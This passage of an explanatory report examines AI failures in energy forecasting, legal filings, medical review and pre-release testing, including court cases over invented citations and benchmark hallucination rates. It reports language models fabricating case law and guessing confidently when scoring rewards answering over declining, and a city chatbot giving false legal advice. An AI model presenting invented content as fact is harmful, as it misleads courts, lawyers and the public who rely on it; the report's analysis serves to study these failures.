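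The company has been developing its forecasting software since 2019. The software uses several kinds of neural network, including transformers, the design behind most large language models. The networks produce a single best estimate and a range of likely outcomes. Some models add up demand from individual customers, while others forecast demand for the whole grid. According to LF Energy's summary of Dellacherie's 2024 talk, the new system greatly improved accuracy and reduced human intervention in the forecasts by 95%. Hydro-Québec's *Annual Review 2024* confirms that its researchers have worked for several years on AI forecasts for its energy traders and the staff who plan grid operations.

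Extreme cold may expose a context failure, because a model has few such days to learn from. Dellacherie reported that during a polar vortex, when temperatures fell to −40°C, Hydro-Québec's system forecast the spikes in demand and operators were able to adjust quickly. This suggests that a learned model can cope with rare weather when its owner builds it for the local climate and keeps updating it. Hydro-Québec trains new models, tries them out in real time and uses feedback from the operators who depend on the forecasts to correct them.

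The evidence comes from the company itself, though, and neither LF Energy nor the annual review gives error rates from before and after the change. The 95% figure measures how much less work people do on the forecasts. A drop could mean that the forecasts rarely need correcting, or that staff have stopped correcting them. Readers could tell which only if Hydro-Québec published the errors of the old and new systems on the same days, with the coldest days shown separately.

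### Hazards that engineers expect

Engineers have described many more ways for AI to fail on a grid than anyone has documented in practice. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, reviewed the uses of AI in American electricity networks for Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. (T&D stands for transmission and distribution, the lines that carry power to customers.) The hazards they describe include these:

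- **Demand from data centres.** The load from a data centre depends on what its computers are doing, and much less on the weather or the time of day. A forecasting model that learned from older patterns of demand could miss sudden changes, which would be a context failure.
- **Control of equipment.** A program that sets voltages or switches lines could recommend something that breaks the grid's physical limits. Developers can train it on a simulated grid first, but the training is only as good as the simulation.
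- **Wildfire alarms.** Some utilities use AI to detect dangerous conditions near power lines, and an alarm can lead to them cutting the power. A false alarm would leave customers without electricity for no reason, while a missed one could let a fire start.
- **Messages to customers and staff.** A chatbot could give a customer wrong information about a bill, or cause panic during a power cut. An assistant that answers engineers' technical questions could mislead someone who is working on important equipment.

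An attacker could also cause the last of these hazards. Stewart and colleagues note that large emergency exercises such as GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation organises, already include malicious social media messages designed to spread panic and hinder repairs. They therefore treat automated outage messages as a risk, even though drafting a social media post seems harmless.

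For control of equipment, Stewart and colleagues describe a design in which a neural network proposes an action and a separate program checks it against the laws of physics before it is carried out. This check would catch a proposal that overloads a line, but would miss one that is physically safe and commercially wrong, such as an inflated price offer. They also want people to be able to take over manually where a mistake would have serious consequences, and they accept more automation for low-risk jobs such as customers' energy reports.

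The same review also reports successes. The utility Entergy Louisiana uses AI with smart meter data to find transformers close to failing and to reroute power around problems. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, but that number is an estimate that depends on how many of the flagged transformers would have failed without the system.

Testing is likely to be weakest at small utilities. Stewart and colleagues write that large utilities can try out several tools in their own test facilities, while small ones often buy a finished product and have little power to make the vendor change it. A small utility may therefore be the first to discover how a product behaves on its network.

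### Why so few failures are on record

The Synergy case is the only one described here in which a regulator found that faulty software had caused a loss and quantified it. The eastern Australian reports rest largely on one vendor's account, the British costs come mainly from the market's design, and the American hazards are predictions. The public record for energy is too thin to estimate how often such software fails.

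Failures may also be hard to see from outside. Market data can show that a battery charged at a strange time, but as Modo Energy points out, they cannot prove why. An owner whose software earns less than it could has little reason to announce it, and doing so could help competitors. Undelivered energy also attracts little attention because the eastern market has no automatic penalty for it and enforcement is rare.

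Failures can also be too short to trigger an individual report from a regulator. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity prices above $5,000 MWh* (2025) explains what caused prices in eastern Australia to average more than A$5,000 per MWh over half an hour. If a bidding error pushed the price to the A$20,300 cap for five minutes and it stayed at A$100 for the other twenty-five, the average would be about A$3,470. The event would not qualify for one of these reports, although the regulator also studies wider price trends every quarter.

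Synergy has to give the ERA full details of how it fixed the Kwinana software, and the ERA can require an independent audit of the fix. If the ERA published those details, other battery owners could check their own software for the same mistake.

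## What has gone wrong in legal work?

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Language models sometimes invent such decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers. This is the best-known legal example of *hallucination*, in which a model presents false content as fact. Anyone with access to a case database can check whether a cited case exists, but it is harder to work out which part of the drafting and review process let a false citation reach a court.

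The problem became widely known in 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

### One filing from chatbot to court

In 2025 Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank in London for £89.4 million. His side asked the court to reverse an order that had given the bank more time, and the papers cited many authorities. The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a judgment that deals with this case and one other, describes how the citations got there:

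1. Al-Haroun did legal research himself, using public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources.
2. His solicitor relied on this research in his own witness statement and did not check it.
3. A barrister saw the documents and advised against making the application. According to the solicitor's side, he did not point out that any citations were fake.
4. The solicitor put the material before the court anyway. Of its 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument.

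One of the invented decisions carried the name of the judge who was dealing with the application.

If a model makes up a case when clearly asked for real ones, the base model is one cause. The judgment does not name the AI tools, so it is unclear whether any of them searched a case database and missed the right source, or generated an answer without searching. The client and the solicitor then both trusted the result, which was also a user failure.

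A model that reported having no suitable case could have prevented the 18 invented cases. So could a research product that looked up every case before displaying it, or a solicitor who spent an hour on the free National Archives database. The absence of each safeguard was therefore one of the causes. Looking up the misused real cases would only have confirmed that they exist, so someone had to read them to detect the misuse.

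The court held that a lawyer must check research before using it, whoever or whatever produced it, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

### When nobody can establish the source

The other half of the judgment concerns Frederick Ayinde, who was seeking temporary housing from a London council. His barrister cited five cases that do not exist. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to house people while they review a decision, when it says only that they "may".

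She denied using AI for legal research. She first said she had taken one of the cases from her own list, but she had since deleted the list on a colleague's advice. Later she suggested she might have read AI-generated summaries in internet search results without realising it. The judges noticed the American spelling "emphasized" and a formulaic style, which only hint at AI use.

The court thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court. The judges referred her to her regulator but decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The court said that professional guidance on AI is "insufficient" on its own, and that heads of chambers and managing partners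 must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

The list, the prompts and the search history are unavailable, so an investigator cannot repeat the request with another model. The barrister did not check the cases, so the user failure is certain, but AI involvement is only probable.

The same difficulty arose in *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided in December 2026. A lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief were fictitious but said she had not used generative AI to write that part. The court did not determine where the fictitious cases came from. A commercial incident tracker still listed generative AI as the system involved, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

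### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Both later explained what had happened in letters prompted by questions from Senator Charles Grassley.

In New Jersey, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against the rules of both the judge and the school. Neals (2025), the judge, writes that his office published an early draft by mistake. He withdrew it after a defence lawyer pointed out errors. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025), the judge, also writes that an early draft went onto the public record without the usual review. He replaced it three days later.

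The judges rightly attributed the mistakes to "human error" and "a lapse in human oversight" respectively, but these were also integration failures, because the AI's output entered a procedure that allowed someone to publish an unreviewed draft. Both offices normally checked drafts in several stages, with software that verifies citations, but these drafts skipped those stages. If the AI tools supplied the false material, they were a cause too.

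Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing and strengthened his review process.

An error in a judge's order can do more immediate damage than one in a brief, because the order takes effect when the judge issues it. In both cases, the parties' lawyers found the mistakes, which a party without a lawyer might have missed.

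### A fake case from an ordinary search

In what may be the most instructive case of 2026, a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. She had not set out to use a chatbot. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a report by the Guardian, which understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

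If that account is right, a rule against chatbots would have made little difference. The search company decided to put a model's answer among the results, and the prosecutor's office had no part in choosing that model. Neals writes in a footnote to his letter that common research tools now include AI that their users cannot avoid. An employer that wants to control which AI its lawyers rely on therefore has to consider search engines and even proofreading software.

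Lawyers can also fail to fix an error after someone has pointed it out. *ai hallucinations* (Masnick, June 2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, decided in Delaware in November, removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in place. Software that searches for quoted words would find fewer problems in the second version of that brief, even though it was just as misleading as the first.

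A lawyer in a New York case, *LeTennier*, argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, published by the state's bar association. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake ones. Even as a description of a tool's quality, 90% is poor. Suppose each citation has a separate 10% chance of being false. The chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one false one is then:

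$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

To get that chance below 5%, the error rate per citation would have to be about one in 400.

### What the count of court cases shows

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of these cases. The list had 116 cases in May 2025, shortly after he started it (Willison 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By 23 November 2026, he had identified 2,334 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

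The cases come from the United States and dozens of other countries. Vaquill, a software vendor, counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in October 2026, or 68%. Charlotin says his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 British cases by late October, including suspected ones.

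Most of the people who filed the false material had no lawyer. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* puts their share at three in five, based on an earlier version of the database with just over 1,400 cases. This suggests that rules for lawyers can reach only part of the problem. It does not prove that people without lawyers make more mistakes than lawyers who use AI, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

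Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though it also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A fake case that an opponent spots and the filer withdraws may never appear in a decision, and one that everybody misses will not. Courts also differ in how seriously they treat the problem. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a federal appeals court merely reminded the lawyer to take care, despite what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of wrong or invented citations.

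The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November. Since only 117 belonged to the fourth quarter, at least 33 of the additions must have been cases from earlier quarters that Charlotin had only just found. The counts for the latest quarters will therefore keep rising for a while.

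As with the reports about AI scribes, the count can't give us an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI. That number seems to be rising. A March 2026 working paper by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, summarised in the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, found that people without lawyers have brought more federal cases since generative AI arrived, and file more documents in each. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use rose while errors fell, the error rate fell faster than the count. But judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem.

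*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. It looked for errors in every paper, including those nobody had complained about. Researchers could properly measure hallucinated citations in legal work in a similar way, by looking up every citation in a random sample of court filings.

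### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers sell AI tools that are meant to avoid making things up by using *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software searches a database of real cases and statutes, passes the most relevant passages to a language model, and instructs the model to base its answer on them. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns a case from the wrong state or one that a later court has overruled, or if the model misreads a suitable case.

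Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI legal research tools in 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?*. They put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 without a legal database. Some questions were ordinary research tasks, some depended on the jurisdiction or on a recent change in the law, and some contained a false assumption to see whether the tool would correct it. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support its claim.

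The legal products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* also notes, while GPT-4 did so in 43%. Retrieval therefore helped but did not solve the problem. The definition of hallucination covers much more than made-up cases, so these figures do not mean that up to a third of answers cited a made-up case. Ask Practical Law AI had a rate at the low end of the range partly because it often did not give a complete answer.

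Those results come from products that ran on 2024 models. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT scored 80% on a legal research test and human lawyers 71%, according to DK Law. The two studies aren't directly comparable because one counted hallucinations and the other scored answers. The newer result suggests that a general chatbot can now answer many legal questions at least as well as a lawyer. But a lawyer who doesn't know the answer will rarely invent a court judgment, so the chatbot's errors can be harder to catch even if its average score is higher.

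Retrieval tools are also still linked to hallucinated case law in court. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI among the tools named in incidents up to December 2025, although most incidents did not identify a tool. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeals court case, as an example.

### How often models guess

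When a search finds nothing useful, much depends on whether the model admits it. Current models differ enormously in this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives them 3,000 factual questions to answer without tools and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. Put simply, if *W* is the number of wrong answers and *D* the number of questions on which the model declines to answer, the rate is:

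$$H = \frac{W}{W + D}$$

The formula excludes correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

This does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly and differ only in how they handle the rest:

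| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a 59% rate | 1,800 | 708 | 492 |
| Model with a 4% rate | 1,800 | 48 | 1,152 |

Models also differ in how much they know. Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers, so it has fewer occasions to guess than most models. A low rate is not enough on its own either. In another comparison, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%). A model can achieve such a low rate by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows.

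Models guess partly because of how developers and testers score them. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank one, a model gains by always answering, as Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out when it introduced the test. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold should be higher for a court filing, where one fake case can do far more harm than a gap in the argument.

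A central evaluator can measure a base model's tendency to guess, but a law firm or software vendor decides which model to use, at what setting, and whether to connect it to a case database. An overall ranking is a poor guide to that choice. The hallucination rate makes up only 5% of Artificial Analysis's main index, so cutting that rate from 59% to 4% would raise a model's score by less than three points out of 100. The best model may also be unavailable. In late September, Google was offering Argon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

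Telling an AI tool not to answer if it is unsure may help less. A British tax tribunal suggested that people do this, but in the Ayinde judgment the High Court disagreed that it would materially reduce the risk. The court said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. The test figures are consistent with that advice, because they come from general questions answered without a search, and even a model that seldom guesses may misread a real case.

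### New York City's MyCity chatbot

AI's legal errors can also affect people outside court. In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website, built with Microsoft's AI services, to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had wrongly said it was legal for landlords to turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, for employers to take a share of their workers' tips, and for shops to refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

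The cause is unclear from the answers alone. The software may have failed to find the city's page on the subject, which would be an integration failure, or the model may have had the right page and misread it. Only someone with access to the system could run the swap test to find out.

Users were less likely to catch these errors than a lawyer is to catch a fake case. Advice about tips comes with no case name to look up, and the city's name on the website gave users a reason to trust it. A café owner who followed the advice might learn of the mistake only from an inspector or a lawsuit, and there is no list like Charlotin's of people who followed it.

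## Why do human checks often miss the errors?

Many of the failures described so far got past someone who could have stopped them. Clinicians signed notes that named the wrong drug, and lawyers filed invented citations. Deployers and lawmakers still rely heavily on human checks. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use.

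### An old objection

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automating routine work changes the jobs of people who run industrial plants or fly aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually includes monitoring the machine. But the owner installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. If it makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time.

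Boredom also makes people miss errors. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Ben Green makes a related argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Of the 41 policy documents he reviewed from around the world, 20 restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress that officials are free to overrule the computer, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green objects that most of the research suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security,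 which makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and harder to hold its vendor or the policymakers responsible.

A rule against solely automated decisions is also easy to get around, since an agency can hire someone to approve everything. But Green also mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

### How rarely a reviewer meets an error

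Suppose a doctor reviews 40 AI-drafted notes a day and the software gets 99% of them right. On average she will meet an error every two and a half days. The chance that a whole day's notes contain no error is:

$$0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$$

On two days out of three, she has no errors to find. Over 220 working days she reviews 8,800 notes, of which 88 contain an error. If she catches half, the other 44 go into patients' records. Her check raises accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, which is worthwhile but far from a guarantee. At one minute per note, she spends more than three hours reading for each error she catches.

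She can't easily tell how well she is doing. She sees only the 44 errors she caught, so the software looks 99.5% accurate to her. If she stopped reading and approved everything, she would still be right 99% of the time.

It may be fair to assume that human reviewers catch half of the errors. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags omissions in medical summaries. Without the tool's help, the three clinicians who tried it found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. They marked about 33 items per document, so rarity can't explain the omissions they missed.

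A better model makes the reviewer less useful, but patients are still better off. At 99.9% accuracy, the same doctor would see about nine errors a year. Even if boredom meant she caught only one in ten, about eight would get through, compared with 44 before. But a hospital that still assumed she caught half would expect only about four to get through.

### What people do with wrong advice

Automation bias includes both following a machine's wrong advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as a nurse might if a sepsis program raises no alert.

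In mid-2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong AI advice affected doctors' diagnoses. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

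Doctors given the correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the estimated difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed set was wrong in half the cases. If scores in the other half were unaffected, the raw scores imply a drop of about 23 points where the advice was wrong.

The trial had no group without AI, which makes that drop hard to interpret. Some of it may reflect how much correct advice helped the other doctors, rather than harm from the wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than their baseline.

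Experience helps, but only up to a point. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
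|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If that made the doctors warier than usual, they might miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Human checks worked better for software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted about a quarter of the software's incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and about 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

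The problem also occurs outside medicine. Green cites a study of London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

### Overruling the machine when it is right

People also reject good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In both cases, they did worse than the AI alone.

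In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something similar with written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that fifty doctors had an hour for up to six cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

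American judges show the same tendency with software that estimates whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Green reports that judges in several places often overruled recommendations to release people before trial, so more people stayed in jail. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore not be enough, because they struggle to distinguish good advice from bad.

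These studies don't yet show that hospitals should remove the doctor. In the written cases, someone had already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. The Oxford trial showed that a model can do much worse when it has to get those facts from a person. Average accuracy can also hide how harmful the errors are. A reviewer who makes several minor decisions worse but stops one fatal dose may be worth keeping. To find out, a hospital would have to count both the errors reviewers introduce and the errors they remove, and weight each by the harm it could do.

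### When checking costs as much as doing the work

A doctor who wants to be sure that an AI scribe left nothing out of a 15-minute consultation may have to listen to the whole recording, and few will. Suppose a note takes six minutes to write by hand, and a draft takes one minute to skim or six to check properly. With 40 notes a day, skimming takes 40 minutes, while proper checking takes four hours, as long as writing the notes by hand. If the hospital bought the scribe to save time and has already booked more patients, doctors will only have time to skim.

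Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made a system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. The opposite response is to stop checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that having the AI explain its answer doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

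The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that modern health care is so rushed that it leaves little time for careful oversight, particularly where money is short. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his short-term proposal that regulators and hospitals give clinicians clear, limited checking duties, along with training and continued monitoring. A busy clinician can at least finish a narrower task, such as comparing every drug in a draft with the patient's prescription list.

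### Does relying on AI wear away skill?

A reviewer also has to know enough to recognize the right answer. Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they don't use, and that they usually have to take over from a machine in unusual situations, when they need more skill than normal. She noted a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of staff who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

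The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. The software was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

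The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, still no better than before it arrived.

The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. But the patients differed between the two periods, and the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382 because a pause in a Polish screening programme had freed capacity for other patients. The data don't show how long the doctors spent looking, so hurry may explain part of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

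A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

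The only significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had the software. Some of them performed few examinations after it was removed, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. If so, it is closer to a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but it could still affect patients who come in on a day when the software is down.

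### Oversight after launch

Few published studies describe how clinicians monitor a system once it is in use. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system afterwards. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, because a hospital may have had a procedure that its researchers did not write about. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes more cautiously that such governance exists, but that the literature describes it incompletely and contains little mature evidence from routine care.

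Continuous oversight is possible. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an AI agent inside a hospital's record system, with technical monitoring and live feedback from clinicians. It also notes that monitoring often covers the wrong things. In one project that followed AI scribes through 8,527 patient encounters, the researchers measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

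### Designs that make checks work better

The strongest evidence is for reversing the usual roles and using AI as a second reader. The doctor examines the bowel as normal, and the software points out anything the doctor may have missed. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* cites an analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% in relative terms and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%, although most of the extra finds were very small. Budzyń and colleagues think the trials may overstate this gain, if the doctors in them had become worse at working without the software.

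A second human reader is less certain to help. If two reviewers each catch half of the 88 errors in the earlier example and their misses are unrelated, 22 errors get through. If they miss the same errors, 44 get through. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there.

Another idea is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should stop them from copying it, but it doesn't help them choose between two answers. The health workers in the Nigerian trial wrote their own plans first and still chose poorly among the model's recommendations.

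Selective alerts direct a reviewer's attention to the passages most likely to be wrong. *CARE* provides only preliminary evidence, from three clinicians who each reviewed 25 documents. When clinicians had the tool, the study's main measure counted an omission as found if either the clinician marked it or the tool flagged it. Clinicians marked only about 52% of the flagged items themselves, so a higher score would not prove that they had noticed more.

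Reviewers can also check a sample thoroughly instead of skimming everything. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, argues that reviewing every message leads to fatigue and mistakes, while occasional unplanned review misses important failures. It recommends asking how a provider selects conversations for review and whether the findings change how the AI responds. A sample can reveal a recurring fault, but it won't protect the patients whose notes aren't checked. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that later audits may be enough for administrative tasks, while decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand.

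Planted errors could show what share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose a hospital adds 50 errors to the doctor's 8,800 notes over a year and removes any she misses before they reach a patient's record. If she catches 25, her catch rate is about 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. If she also corrected 40 real errors, there were probably about 80, and she missed the other 40. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

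Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but direct evidence of this for AI outputs seems to be lacking. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A hospital could reduce that risk by telling its doctors in advance that some errors will be planted and showing them afterwards which ones were.

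## Could better testing before release have found these failures?

If reviewers miss many errors once a system is running, finding more of them before release would help, but testers can only test what exists at the time. A developer usually releases a base model well before a hospital or bank connects it to its own records, chooses the settings and trains its staff. Testers can find out that the base model invents court cases, but not that one hospital's software files notes under the wrong patient, because nobody has connected the model to that software yet.

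### A ladder of tests

Testers can approach real use in steps, each of which takes in more of the eventual setting and usually costs more.

| Test | What it can reveal | Main costs | Who has what it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style benchmark | Gaps in the model's knowledge | A little computing | Anyone with access to the model |
| Realistic tasks | Trouble with messy documents or a particular job | Experts' time to write and mark the tasks | Developers and central evaluators, with help from the sector |
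| Simulated users | Some of the ways a conversation can go wrong | Computing, plus a check against real people | Developers and central evaluators |
| Trial with real users | What people leave out, misread or ignore | Weeks of work and payments to participants | Anyone who can recruit the right people |
| Silent running beside existing practice | Problems with local data, connections and settings | Months of access to live data, and staff time | The deployer |
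| Supervised use | How staff respond, and what happens to the people they serve | Close checking, and some risk of harm | The deployer |

Most published evaluations fall near the top of this table. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reviewed 84 papers on AI agents. Of those papers, 30% measured something about the people involved, such as trust or usability, and only 15% combined this with technical measures. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 health care studies, only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

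### Exams and realistic tasks

Exam questions are easy to test with because they already exist and a computer can mark them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their ten scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. But in several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so they did little to predict which scenarios would go badly.

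Realistic tasks are a harder test. Raman and colleagues cite a study in which models that did well on licensing exams performed up to 15% worse when diagnosing patients from real hospital data.

Experts have to write and mark such tasks, so a test may contain very few of them. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced that figure to 33 of 64 answers about four written cases, each in 16 versions. The four cases covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Using 16 versions of each case shows how sensitive the model is to those changes, but it doesn't test the model on other emergencies, such as a stroke or a heart attack.

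The worst answers from New York's MyCity chatbot concerned everyday matters such as tips and cash, so even a small set of realistic questions would probably have exposed them. The city's rules are public, so an outside tester could have checked the answers against them.

### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the patient or customer. It can hold thousands of conversations for little money. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial using simulated patients, which held 300 conversations with the same three chatbots.

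| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
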